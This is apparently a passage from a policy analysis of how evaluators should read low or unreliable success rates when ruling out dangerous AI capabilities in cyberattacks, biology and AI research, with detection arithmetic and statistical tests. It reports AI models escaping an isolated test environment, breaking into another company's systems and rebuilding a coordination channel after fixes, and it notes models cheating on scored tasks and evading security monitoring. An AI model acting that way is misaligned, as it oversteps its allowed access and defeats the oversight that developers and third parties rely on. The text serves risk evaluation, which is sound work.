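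The share of problems solved kept growing over thousands of attempts, but each further gain took many more attempts than the last. Schaeffer and colleagues explained why in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025). On any single problem, the chance of failing every time shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. Progress across a benchmark is much slower because, once the easy problems are solved, the remaining ones have tiny success rates. In ten attempts, a model will almost certainly solve a problem that it gets right 50% of the time, but it has only a 1% chance of solving one that it gets right 0.1% of the time. With 1,000 attempts, that 1% chance rises to 63%.

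A benchmark average is a poor guide to what an attacker could do by trying repeatedly. An attacker usually has a particular task in mind, so the relevant figure is the model's success rate on that task. Repeated attempts may well succeed if that rate is 0.1%, but they never will if it is zero.

All of these gains depend on a verifier. In programming, automatic tests identified working solutions. Brown and colleagues also tried mathematics problems without an automatic checker, choosing among the answers by majority vote or with a second model trained to score them. The chance that at least one answer was correct kept rising with more attempts, but these methods stopped improving much after a few hundred because they failed to select correct answers the model had produced.

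An imperfect checker limits what repeated attempts can achieve. Suppose a model is right in 1% of its attempts, and a checker accepts every right answer but also accepts 2% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, the checker will accept about 100 right answers and 198 wrong ones. An attacker who uses the first accepted answer will be right about a third of the time, however many attempts the model makes. To do better, the attacker needs a better checker or a way to test several accepted answers in the real world.

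The argument for counting a single success is strong only where the attacker has a good way to check answers. Otherwise, pass@k overstates what the attacker would get, because it counts k attempts as a success even if the attacker can't tell which answer is correct.

### Rare successes at the scale of deployment

Developers test a model hundreds or thousands of times, and customers may then use it millions of times. If a model gives a dangerous output once in 10,000 attempts, evaluators who make 1,000 attempts have about a 90% chance of never seeing one. A million attempts after release would produce about 100 such outputs.

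In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones and colleagues proposed a way to anticipate these cases. For each prompt in a modest sample, they estimate the probability that the model gives the unwanted output. Most of these probabilities are close to zero, so they focus on the highest ones, measure how the maximum rises as they add prompts, and extrapolate to a much larger number of prompts. The method works because the highest probability among a million prompts is likely to be far greater than the highest among a thousand, and the increase follows a fairly regular pattern. They forecast behaviours such as helping with dangerous chemical synthesis at up to 1,000 times the number of queries they had tested.

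A developer that saw no dangerous output in 1,000 attempts can't assume the risk is low over a million, but it can estimate that risk from the near misses in its data. The method is better suited to single answers than to long operations. It forecasts how often a model will produce a certain output, and completing an attack takes much more than a page of dangerous instructions.

The scale argument also has to count only attempts to build a weapon, leaving out ordinary uses such as help with chemistry homework. If ten groups want to use a model for mass murder and each tries 100 times, there will be 1,000 attempts. At a success rate of 1 in 10,000, the expected number of successes is 0.1.

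Many people are willing to try common crimes such as fraud or extortion, so even a low success rate can lead to many victims. There would be far fewer attempts at catastrophic attacks, unless one group can automate thousands of them. But even an expected 0.1 successes is not reassuring when each success could kill thousands of people.

### A lower bar for danger than for a product

A model should be called dangerous at a much lower success rate than it would need to be called ready for customers, because a dangerous capability does harm when it succeeds, whereas customers are hurt by a product's failures.

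Let p be a product's success rate, V the value of a good result to a customer and L the loss from a bad one. The product is worth using if pV > (1 − p)L, or equivalently if p > L/(V + L). If the loss from a bad result is nine times the value of a good one, p has to be above 90%.

Let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds, H the harm from a successful attack, and C the cost of safeguards for each attacker they would stop. If the attacker makes one attempt, the safeguards are worth having when pH is greater than C, which means p must exceed C/H. If H is $100 million and C is $1 million, p must exceed 1%. If the attacker can make 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success must exceed 1%, which takes a success rate of only about 0.01% per attempt.

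| Decision | Minimum success rate in the example |
|---|---|
| Selling the product | 90% |
| Adding safeguards against one attempt | 1% |
| Adding safeguards against 100 attempts | About 0.01% |

The numbers are invented, but the gap between the first row and the others would remain for any harm much larger than the cost of preventing it, including severe harm as OpenAI's framework defines it.

The calculation still sets the bar above zero. It assumes that the safeguards would work and that the attacker couldn't do the same thing without the model. If an attacker could already buy an equivalent exploit, H should include only the additional harm, which raises the bar. If the safeguards would also block thousands of legitimate users, C is higher, which raises it too. Musheno raised the same considerations against counting every impressive skill as dangerous, and they can justify ignoring some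 successes. But they concern how much difference a success would make and the burden of preventing one, so they give no reason to require that the model succeed most of the time.

### Doubts about a lone success

Developers can reply that one success in many attempts may be luck, a scoring error or a shortcut. This objection gets stronger with more attempts. If a scorer wrongly accepts 1 in 100 failed attempts, a model that can't do a task has a 39% chance of at least one recorded success in 50 attempts. Evaluators who use pass@50 without checking the successes would often report an ability that doesn't exist.

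A model can also score well by taking a shortcut. When METR tested models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, it ran each one eight times on 131 tasks and used another AI model to look for cheating. It set the score of flagged runs to zero and read the most suspicious transcripts by hand. For its RE-Bench result, Google checked that the best-scoring run hadn't just exploited a flaw in the scoring.

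Evaluators can settle most of these doubts without asking the model to succeed again. If a model produces an exploit, they can run it on a clean copy of the target. If it works there, the scorer was right, even if the model failed the previous 49 times. A shortcut that depends on something in the test, such as a file containing the answer, won't work on the clean copy. A shortcut that does work there is a method of attack, such as guessing a weak password that real administrators also use.

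A lucky exploit does as much damage as a skilful one, so a model's success is hard to dismiss as luck. It should be compared with what an attacker could get by luck without the model. The model adds nothing if a program that feeds random inputs to a browser finds the same flaw just as often for the same money. But if random search would take centuries and the model takes 50 attempts, the model puts the browser at risk even if its success is lucky.

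## What a failed attempt costs in cyber, biology and AI research

A model that succeeds in one attempt out of ten would be very dangerous if an attacker used it to search for a browser flaw on their own computer, because they could fail 50 times without anyone noticing. It would be much less dangerous if they used it to try to get into a bank's network, because 50 attempts would probably set off an alarm long before the last one.

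There is therefore a position between requiring reliable success and counting any success. On this view, the success rate that makes a model dangerous varies with the threat, depending on the resources an attempt takes, whether a failure exposes the attacker, and whether the attacker can recognise a success.

### A simple model of detection

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and defenders detect each failure with probability q. The attacker keeps trying until they succeed or the defenders detect them. A failure that nobody notices has probability (1 − p)(1 − q) and leaves the attacker where they started. If P is the chance of succeeding before detection, then

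P = p + (1 − p)(1 − q)P

which gives

P = p / (p + (1 − p)q)

An attacker who can make only k attempts has a lower chance of success, P × (1 − [(1 − p)(1 − q)]^k). The table shows both chances for p = 0.1. The numbers are illustrative and don't describe any real attack.

| Chance that defenders detect a failure (q) | Up to 3 attempts | Up to 10 attempts | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 65% | 100% |
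| 0.1 | 25% | 46% | 53% |
| 0.5 | 17% | 18% | 18% |

If failures never expose the attacker, a model with a 10% success rate eventually succeeds, and a more reliable model only saves time and money. Reliability matters much more if defenders notice half of the failures. A model with a 50% success rate would then have a 67% chance of succeeding before detection, compared with 18% for the 10% model in the table. For an attacker who can afford only three attempts, the cost of each attempt matters more than a small risk of detection.

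The formula implies that the attacker's odds of succeeding before detection are the odds of success on a single attempt divided by q, the chance that defenders notice a failure. Halving q therefore helps the attacker exactly as much as doubling the odds of success on each attempt. A developer that measures only how often a model succeeds can't calculate the attacker's odds, because they also depend on q.

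The model assumes that p and q stay the same across attempts and that the outcomes are independent. It also assumes that the attacker knows when an attempt has worked, that defenders don't stop a successful attack in time, and that detection ends the attack for good. The last assumption often overstates how much detection protects defenders. If ten separate attackers each have an 18% chance of success, and catching one doesn't stop the others, there is an 87% chance that at least one succeeds.

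Even a single attack can continue after it is detected. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Weeks earlier, according to a timeline cited in Musheno's article for CSIS, an outage had led OpenAI to discover unauthorised activity by models in training. OpenAI fixed the immediate flaws and resumed training. Within days the agents had rebuilt the channel they had been using to coordinate, and they later used it during the break-in.

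### Searching offline and breaking in

*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl et al., 2025) draws nearly the same distinction for cyberattacks. An environment is stateful if it keeps a record of earlier attempts, like a login page that locks an account after too many wrong passwords, and non-stateful if the attacker can reset it or work on identical copies. The paper measures success by pass@1 in stateful environments and by pass@k in non-stateful ones.

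They also argued that cybersecurity suits repeated attempts unusually well, because successes are easy to recognise and one can make up for many failures. To test the effect of a small budget, they gave an open model 36 challenges from a hacking contest for high school students. It solved 58% with one attempt each. They could raise that score by more than 40% with eight hours on a high-end graphics chip, costing less than $36.

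Having the model rewrite its own instructions after each failure worked best. Independent retries worked less well, so an ordinary pass@k score would have understated what an attacker could do for the same money. We probably can't infer much from the size of the gain about today's models or hardened software, since the tasks were puzzles for teenagers. But an attacker with a stronger model could learn from failures in the same way.

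An attacker who gets only one chance at the real target can still practise beforehand. Wei and colleagues trained the model on 33 of its own successful runs from a separate set of challenges, and it then did better on challenges it hadn't seen. Pass@1 is still the right measure for a stateful target, but an attacker who can retrain the model may get a higher pass@1 than the developer measured.

Irregular tested GPT-5.6 Sol on both kinds of work. Sol solved 19 of the 197 challenges in Irregular's FrontierCyber suite, and the flaws it found included high-impact zero-days. *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes each success as a compromise of a current, commonly used system under controlled conditions. Irregular estimated that an experienced practitioner would typically need several days to find and exploit one of the flaws, which was in a widely used database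 system.

The only consequence of a failure in this test is lost computing time. Irregular's *FrontierCyber*, which describes the test's design, says that every run starts from the same configuration and that a hidden value proves when the model has reached its objective. Irregular mentions penalties for triggering alarms only as a possible later addition. In the formula, q is therefore zero. That is realistic for finding flaws in a database that anyone can install or a phone that anyone can buy, but not for attacking somebody else's network.

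So Sol's low score on FrontierCyber is not very reassuring. Someone who would accept a flaw in any popular product could let the model work through a long list and keep whatever it found. Sol would be less useful for getting into one particular product, since it might fail at that one however often it tried.

The computing time can be cheap. SecureWorld's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Autonomously Discovers, Exploits Zero-Days* reports that 1,000 runs of Anthropic's Mythos Preview on the code of one operating system cost less than $20,000, or under $20 each, and produced several dozen findings. A finding may not be a usable attack, but even if only one run in 1,000 led to something valuable, many criminal groups and any government could afford the $20,000.

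An attacker may run out of time before running out of money, because software makers fix flaws. In one of Irregular's challenges, Sol completed a working exploit five hours after developers had added a fix to the software's source code. The fix reached users in a new release four days later. An attacker in that position could have failed many times and still had an exploit before most users were protected.

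Avoiding detection is a different matter. Irregular's Atomic suite consists of 22 shorter challenges of medium and hard difficulty, in three groups. Sol solved all 22 at least once, so a report based only on whether it ever succeeded would show no weakness. Its average success rates were less even:

- simulated network attacks: 98%
- finding and exploiting flaws: 91%
- evading security and monitoring tools: 56%

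For the second group, solving every challenge at least once is close to what an attacker cares about, because the attacker can retry in private. For evasion, the average success rate is more informative, because a failure may alert the defender. A model that had to escape notice at five separate points, with a 56% chance at each, would go undetected only about 5.5% of the time. This calculation assumes that Irregular's challenges are typical of real defences, which they may not be. It also assumes that every failure would alert the defender, but a failed evasion challenge doesn't always correspond to an alert that someone reads.

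Irregular concluded that Sol "remains unreliable" at carrying out many types of cyber operation from start to finish without help. It also found weaknesses in Sol's operational security, the precautions attackers take to avoid exposing themselves. In such operations, unreliability is an obstacle to an attacker. Irregular tested Sol without the cybersecurity safeguards that OpenAI applies to the public version, which ordinary users would have found harder to misuse.

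A model can get much better at breaking real products in a laboratory without getting much better at evading detection. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, from September, reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 FrontierCyber challenges, which test the first ability, compared with 34 for Sol on the same version of the suite. (Irregular updates the suite as products change, so these scores can't be compared with Sol's 19 of 197 in July.) On evasion, Astra averaged 52% and Sol 51%.

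Astra solved 20 of the 22 Atomic challenges at least once, two fewer than Sol had in July. It averaged 100% in the two groups other than evasion, so the two challenges it never solved must have been about evasion. More attempts at those two might not have helped an attacker even if nobody had been watching.

Irregular described Astra as able to "consistently find and exploit high-impact vulnerabilities", although the model failed at 62% of the FrontierCyber challenges. A developer could have described the same score by writing that the model does not consistently solve them. Irregular's wording suits this kind of task better because an attacker can discard the failures.

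A single score for a whole operation can hide the difference between these stages. Suppose a model builds a working exploit in 2% of its attempts, and the exploit gets past a target's defences 80% of the time. A test that requires both in one run would score the model at 1.6%. But a patient attacker would keep working offline until the exploit was ready, then use it once with an 80% chance of success. End-to-end tests therefore understate the danger if they make the model start again whenever the private part of the work fails.

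### Experiments that use up time and materials

A failed attempt is a bigger setback in biology than in cyber, and a novice may manage only three attempts where a hacker could make 3,000. Musheno attributes the rapid progress in cyber partly to the whole operation taking place on computers, with results that are easy to check. A model can't supply biological materials or do laboratory work by itself. Each failed experiment uses up supplies and possibly weeks of work, and companies that screen orders for synthetic DNA may notice a suspicious customer.

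The best evidence on novices is the laboratory trial that Musheno cited, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. Between June and August 2025, the participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together model how a laboratory makes a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet without AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

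Four of the 77 people with AI models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant.

These rates are in effect the chance of at least one success in eight weeks, not the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Participants could try each task as often as they liked, the laboratory supplied the materials, and for one task they could send in samples every day and get test results within 24 hours. Most real novices would have to pay for the materials they used in failed attempts and would get less feedback.

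The participants' conversations with the models suggest why retries didn't help more. The models often gave wrong answers on the task that required participants to choose among genetic sequences and laboratory supplies. People with AI models submitted their first requests for materials sooner than people without them, but they asked for the right materials about as often. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may lack the knowledge to recognise a wrong or incomplete answer, though the trial didn't test that directly. Some of the difficulty may have been in the manual lab work. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any other resource, including each of the AI models.

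The trial is weak evidence that AI models make no difference. So few people finished the sequence that, if models had doubled the odds of finishing, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. The researchers had expected far more people to finish, about 19% without models and 40% with them.

Other results from the trial suggest a modest benefit. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of people with AI models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The researchers also tracked 22 stages, and a larger share of the group with models reached 21 of them. In an analysis they hadn't planned in advance, they pooled the tasks and estimated that AI help made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

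The models are also more than a year old, and the participants had only four hours of training in how to use them. In the group with models, 40% never uploaded an image for analysis. However, the trial could also overstate the risk, because the researchers left out some of the hardest parts of a real project, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate. A developer could cite the trial as a reason to doubt that models with high test scores make novices dangerous, but not to rule out that danger for a model released in late 2026.

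People with a well-equipped laboratory can tolerate a much lower success rate. In August 2026, according to Musheno, researchers used AI models to generate thousands of candidate genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They made and tested nearly 300, and 16 worked. A success rate of about one in 18 was good enough because the laboratory could tell which genomes worked. But the project needed expert researchers, specially trained models and extensive screening. Far fewer people could do the same with a dangerous virus than could ask a chatbot for help.

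SecureBio's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol could substantially help some laboratory experts fits this pattern. SecureBio tested pre-release versions of Sol, including one without the usual refusals, and disabled the filters for biological content. According to OpenAI, Sol or the version without refusals got the highest scores to date on several expert-level biology tests, including 68.4% on one about human pathogens. The gains over GPT-5.5 were smaller on practical computer work, such as reproducing biological AI tools from published papers, where the score rose from 82% to 85%.

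SecureBio also found important limitations in Sol's judgment, communication and decisions involving risk. An expert can make up for much of this by rejecting a bad suggestion before a month of work goes into it, but a novice who relies on the model's judgment can't. These limitations are therefore a stronger reason to rule out a dangerous capability when the threshold concerns novices than when it concerns trained scientists.

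Even if a model can do one step reliably, that may make little difference if the next step is hard. SecureBio found that the version without refusals "reliably identified" a known way around one commercial system for screening DNA orders, but described the method as practically inconvenient. A success rate measured on a computer may leave out most of what an attempt would require in the real world.

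### Research that scores itself and research that needs judgment

A failed experiment at an AI company exposes nobody. It uses computing power and somebody's attention, and AI companies already spend heavily on both. OpenAI reports that by mid-August 2026 its typical researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI agents a day at public prices. In total, the agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday.

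Whether a failure matters then depends mostly on how long it takes a person to notice it. Suppose a researcher gives an agent a task that would take the researcher H hours, spends m hours checking the result, and does the task personally if the agent has failed. Ignoring computing costs and assuming the check catches every error, delegating saves time on average when the agent's probability of success, p, is greater than m/H. For a six-hour task that takes half an hour to check, the agent needs to succeed only about 8% of the time. If the check takes three hours, the agent needs to succeed more than half the time.

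The first kind of task is common in AI research, where it is often easy to measure whether a program runs faster or a small model's test score rises. In OpenAI's limited test, GPT-5.6 Sol cut a small model's training time by only about a tenth. But in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) cite a project in which agents ran a large automated search on the same sort of problem and beat a human baseline. The two set-ups differ too much for a direct comparison, but the large number of automatically scored trials could plausibly explain much of the gap.

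Agents still need a lot of help with longer tasks. In September OpenAI reported that over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had involved at least one human intervention. The share of these tasks that agents completed without help was therefore less than half the headline success rate. OpenAI used an AI agent to judge which tasks had succeeded and left out those with an uncertain outcome. It didn't explain what counted as an intervention, which could range from a one-line reminder to a complete change of plan.

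This finding is good evidence that OpenAI's agents can't yet replace its researchers, but much weaker evidence that they don't speed up research, because a researcher who steps in once during an eight-hour task may still save most of a day. Kirgis and colleagues note that in July OpenAI advertised that Sol had helped post-train the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna and had saved its researchers several weeks. The GPT-5.6 system card, in which OpenAI judged Sol not yet reliable at full post-training recipes, doesn't mention this. The two claims can both be true if researchers made up for Sol's unreliability.

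Kirgis and colleagues tested AI agents on research that nobody can score automatically. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Each agent had six days, $3,000 in model credits, and additional computing power for experiments. The papers' authors then reviewed the results as if they were conference submissions.

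The agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired nearly every technical fault themselves, which most of the collaborators surveyed beforehand had not expected. But the authors rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6. They thought the agents had chosen their data and experiments badly and drawn conclusions that the evidence didn't support. One agent tried a few approaches without success and concluded that no approach of that kind could work.

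More time or money would probably not have fixed these papers. Both agents gave up their most ambitious ideas within ten hours and finished with more than half of their credits unspent. Their AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human experts, and an agent's own reviewer never recommended acceptance, even after repeated revisions. The agents responded mainly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again.

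If those AI reviewers can tell good research from bad, a company could run 1,000 such projects and read only the few that pass. At $3,000 per project, the credits would cost at most $3 million, which is not much for a large AI company. Kirgis and colleagues couldn't establish whether the reviewers can do this, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as accurate. Without a trustworthy automatic reviewer, experts would have to sort through the papers, and a careful review takes days.

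Two papers are also a very small sample. A system that produced an acceptable paper 30% of the time would fail twice in a row about half the time, although it would be less likely to fail this badly. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and they had their own preferred answers to the questions. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software and saw nearly all the same failures, so the failures weren't unique to one model.

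Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much AI progress comes from research on open-ended questions and how much from steadily improving a measurable score. If most of it comes from improving scores, agents that can't write a decent paper could still speed up the field a great deal.

### Threats for which unreliability is a reason for a rule-out

"Cannot reliably" is a good reason to rule out a capability when the attacker gets few attempts and can't rehearse. Long intrusions into closely monitored networks are the clearest example in cybersecurity. The argument works best when there are few possible attackers and targets, because a small chance of success repeated across thousands of companies will produce some successful attacks. A developer that relies on this argument also needs to measure how often the model's failures would give the attacker away. Neither FrontierCyber nor the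 UK AI Security Institute's attack simulations, which had no active defenders, can provide that figure.

Unreliability is also a good reason to rule out a dangerous capability when the model has to provide the judgment as well as the work, as when a novice attempts a long biological project or an AI system is meant to run a research programme without supervision. In both cases, extra attempts produce more candidates, but nobody involved can tell which ones are good. Unreliability becomes a weaker reason as soon as someone with expertise joins in, so a developer would have to rule out the capability separately for each kind of user.

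A low success rate is weak grounds for ruling out a dangerous capability when an attacker can develop exploits in private, or when AI research can be scored automatically. In those cases, it mostly means that success takes more time and money, and the developer would have to show that this is more than the people it is worried about can spend.

OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity covers both developing exploits in private and carrying out complete attacks on hardened targets. A model that completes such an attack one time in 20 might trip an alarm on nearly all of its failed attempts, which would be a fair argument that it falls short of the threshold. A model with the same success rate at developing exploits would need about 20 attempts per exploit, but all of them would run on the attacker's own machines, where failures wouldn't alert the target.

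## How far a measured failure rate can be trusted

A success rate of one in 20 means different things for a break-in and for exploit development, but a developer first has to know that the rate is one in 20. Evaluators often estimate it from ten runs or fewer. Those runs may understate the model's success rate by chance, or because the model lacked tools and computing time that an attacker would give it. Even an accurate failure rate applies only to the model tested, and the developer may release a more capable one within weeks.

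### What ten failures can establish

Suppose a model fails ten attempts out of ten. If its true success rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)^10. To set an upper limit on p, evaluators can find the value at which ten straight failures would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^10 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 26%

With 95% confidence, the developer can rule out a success rate above about 26%, but not a rate of 20%, which would give an attacker one success in five attempts on average. The upper limit falls slowly as more attempts fail.

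| Failures in a row | Upper limit on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 16 | 17% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 29,956 | 0.01% |

When a model fails every one of more than about 20 attempts, the upper limit on its success rate is close to 3 divided by the number of attempts. The last row is the success rate at which, in the earlier invented example, safeguards against an attacker with 100 attempts become worth their cost. No developer will make 30,000 attempts at a browser attack that takes several days, so counting failures can't establish a rate that low for long tasks. The developer also has to look at how the model failed. Ten runs that all stop at the first obstacle are more reassuring than ten that all stop just short of the goal, although both give an upper limit of 26%.

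Mixed results are just as imprecise. If a model succeeds in three of ten attempts, the two-sided 95% interval for its true success rate is about 7% to 65%. An attacker would need about 15 attempts per success at the low end and fewer than two at the high end.

The same arithmetic applies to claims that a model is reliable. To show with 95% confidence that a model succeeds at least 99% of the time, evaluators would need 299 successes in a row.

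Chance can affect whether a model passes a capability test. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 system card reports results on 15 simulated network attacks, with 16 attempts at each. A model passed a scenario if at least one attempt worked. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12 scenarios, the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking passed 11, and GPT-5.5 passed 14. GPT-5.4 Thinking failed a firewall scenario that GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.5 both passed. It may have been worse at that kind of attack, or it may have failed by chance, since a model with a 10% chance of success per attempt would fail all 16 about 19% of the time.

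### A statistical test for absence

Evaluators usually assume that a model lacks a dangerous capability until it succeeds at something. Under that assumption, the less they test, the easier it is to rule the capability out. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Bukkapatnam and Karuturi proposed a test that instead assumes the capability is present until the evidence shows otherwise.

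The developer first chooses a safety limit, p₀, and assumes that the model's success rate is at least that high. It then runs n independent trials and counts the successes, k. If the true rate were exactly p₀, the chance of seeing k or fewer successes would be

P(X ≤ k) = Σ C(n, i) × p₀^i × (1 − p₀)^(n − i), summed from i = 0 to k

If a model with a success rate of p₀ would have a 5% chance or less of succeeding as few times as the tested model did, the developer can conclude that the tested model's success rate is below p₀. With p₀ at 1%, this takes 299 trials without a success, or 473 trials with one. The developer can therefore still rule out the capability after a single success, but needs many more trials.

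With p₀ at 10%, ten trials are too few even if the model fails all of them, because a model at the limit would do so about 35% of the time. The developer needs at least 29 trials to bring that chance below 5%. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their methods to published data and reported that several widely cited evaluations were too small to support the negative findings drawn from them, given the safety limits those findings implied.

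A model whose true success rate is below the 1% limit can also fail this test. If the test allows no successes in 299 trials, a model with a true success rate of 0.1% would pass about 74% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.5% would pass only 22% of the time. The probability that such a model passes is the test's power. A developer whose model is only slightly below the limit needs many more trials to have a good chance of showing that it is below.

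Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also proposed a sequential version, in which evaluators update the evidence after each trial and stop once it is strong enough. Suppose evaluators want to tell a model with a 10% success rate from one with a 1% rate, with at most a 5% chance of error in either direction. They track how much more likely the results are under the 1% rate than under the 10% rate. Each failure multiplies this ratio by 1.1 (0.99/0.90), and each success divides it by ten. They can stop and rule out the 10% rate when the ratio reaches 19, which takes 31 straight failures. One success would cancel about 24 failures. A fixed-length test with the same error limits would need 61 trials. According to the paper, the sequential method needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent.

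A developer that tests many capabilities is more likely to clear one by mistake. If a model were exactly at the limit for 20 separate capabilities, tests with a 5% error rate would wrongly clear at least one of them about 64% of the time. The Bonferroni correction, one of those in the paper, divides the permitted error by the number of tests. With 20 tests and a 1% limit, it raises the number of consecutive failures needed to clear each capability from 299 to 597.

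A developer would have to choose p₀ for each threat and justify the choice, because neither the test nor the capability thresholds quoted earlier provide a value. A 10% limit might be reasonable for break-ins to closely monitored systems, but far too high for exploits that an attacker can develop in private.

Evaluators also have to decide which trials to count together. If a model fails all 30 trials on each of ten tasks, the 300 failures limit its average success rate across those tasks to about 1%. For any single task, the limit is about 9.5%, which is the relevant figure if an attacker can choose the task.

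### The same model with better tools

A confidence limit applies only to the setup that the evaluators used. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example from the testing of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. In one benchmark, the model exploited only 5% of a set of buffer overflows, flaws that let an attacker write data outside the memory set aside for it. When researchers on another project gave the model better supporting software, it exploited 71% with one attempt each and all of them with several attempts. Thousands more trials with the original software would only have made the 5% estimate more precise.

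Anthropic scored Claude Sonnet 3.6 at 0.21 on RE-Bench and METR scored it at 0.51, a gap that is harder to interpret. The gap is ten times the difference between Anthropic's scores for Sonnet 3.6 and the next version, Sonnet 3.7, which scored 0.24. But Anthropic warned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's, so the gap is good evidence that RE-Bench scores depend heavily on the method, but weak evidence that Anthropic did a poor job of elicitation.

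The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) made a cleaner comparison in 2026, changing only the number of tokens (short pieces of text) a model could process. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI reported that with a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task, GPT-5.5 succeeded every time on five of the six tasks that would take a human expert more than eight hours. Without the cap, it also solved the sixth on every attempt. A report that GPT-5.5 could not reliably complete all six tasks would therefore have been true only under the cap.

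AISI kept the cap to compare new models with old ones, and it acknowledged that the cap understates what the models can do. The cap makes sense for measuring a trend but not for ruling out a capability, since an attacker has no reason to keep to it. AISI allowed 100 million tokens for long attack simulations and still expected recent models to do better with more.

Barnett and Thiergart argued that tests can establish a lower bound on what a model can do but not an upper bound, because nobody can be sure they have found the best tools and prompts. Taken literally, this would make it impossible to rule out any capability, even for a model that can barely write a sentence. They allowed an exception in principle for misuse by people, because evaluators then need to find only what an attacker could get the model to do.

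For that to work, evaluators must be better than the attackers at finding dangerous uses. Evaluators often have advantages, such as a version of the model that refuses fewer requests or the ability to train it on the dangerous task. OpenAI gave AISI such a lower-refusal version of GPT-5.5. But a government could have more money and expertise than the evaluators, and anyone who stole the model's weights could retrain it too. A developer can therefore rule out misuse by amateurs with more confidence than misuse by a state. Barnett and Thiergart were more pessimistic about a model that acts against its developer's wishes, since it might use abilities that no human tester had found.

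### Ten runs on a simulated network

Results on The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step attack simulation, show how hard it can be to separate the effects of chance, setup and model updates. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete the simulation. The table shows six published results, each based on ten attempts. The ranges are two-sided 95% intervals calculated from the counts.

| Model | Where the result appeared | Completed attacks | Plausible success rate |
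|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version | AISI's first report on the model | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | AISI's May update | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 system card | 1 of 10 | 0.3–45% |
| GPT-5.5 | AISI's May update | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 system card | 2 of 10 | 3–56% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 system card | 7 of 10 | 35–93% |

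The earlier version of Mythos Preview completed three attacks and the later version completed six. If the two were equally capable, the later version would account for at least six of the nine about 18% of the time, so the difference could easily be luck. But the later version also completed another simulated network, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts, which the earlier version had never done. Together, these results make a real improvement more likely. AISI concluded that a model's abilities can change noticeably between versions released under the same name.

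The earlier failure on Cooling Tower, a simulation of an industrial control system, was also easy to misread. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* explains that the model got stuck in the ordinary computer network leading to the industrial equipment. Its failure was therefore little evidence of whether it could attack the equipment itself.

The difference between OpenAI's two models is harder to attribute to luck. In the GPT-5.6 card, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also completed nine attacks between them, and Sol completed seven of those. If the two models were equally capable, Sol would complete at least seven of the nine only about 3.5% of the time.

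The three results for GPT-5.5 conflict less than they seem to, because counts of one, two and three successes are to be expected even if neither the model nor the test changed. If the model's true success rate were 20%, three sets of ten attempts would produce the same count only about 6% of the time.

The figures may differ for reasons other than chance, though. AISI did not explain in May why its figure differed from the one in the GPT-5.5 card. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* labels the OpenAI model in AISI's chart "GPT-5.5-Cyber", which suggests that AISI tested a special version, but AISI itself calls it GPT-5.5. OpenAI says in the GPT-5.6 card that it generally takes comparison scores from recent versions of older models, which may account for the third figure. Without more information from AISI or OpenAI, nobody can tell how much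 of the variation came from chance.

Another of GPT-5.5's results from AISI changed between the two cards. On expert-level hacking tasks, the GPT-5.5 card reports 66.7% for one attempt and 90.5% for the best of five. The GPT-5.6 card lists GPT-5.5 at 85.0% without specifying the number of attempts. The percentages fit 21 tasks in the first card and 20 in the second, so AISI may also have changed the test. A reader who compared GPT-5.6 Sol's 95.0% with the older 66.7% would greatly overestimate the improvement.

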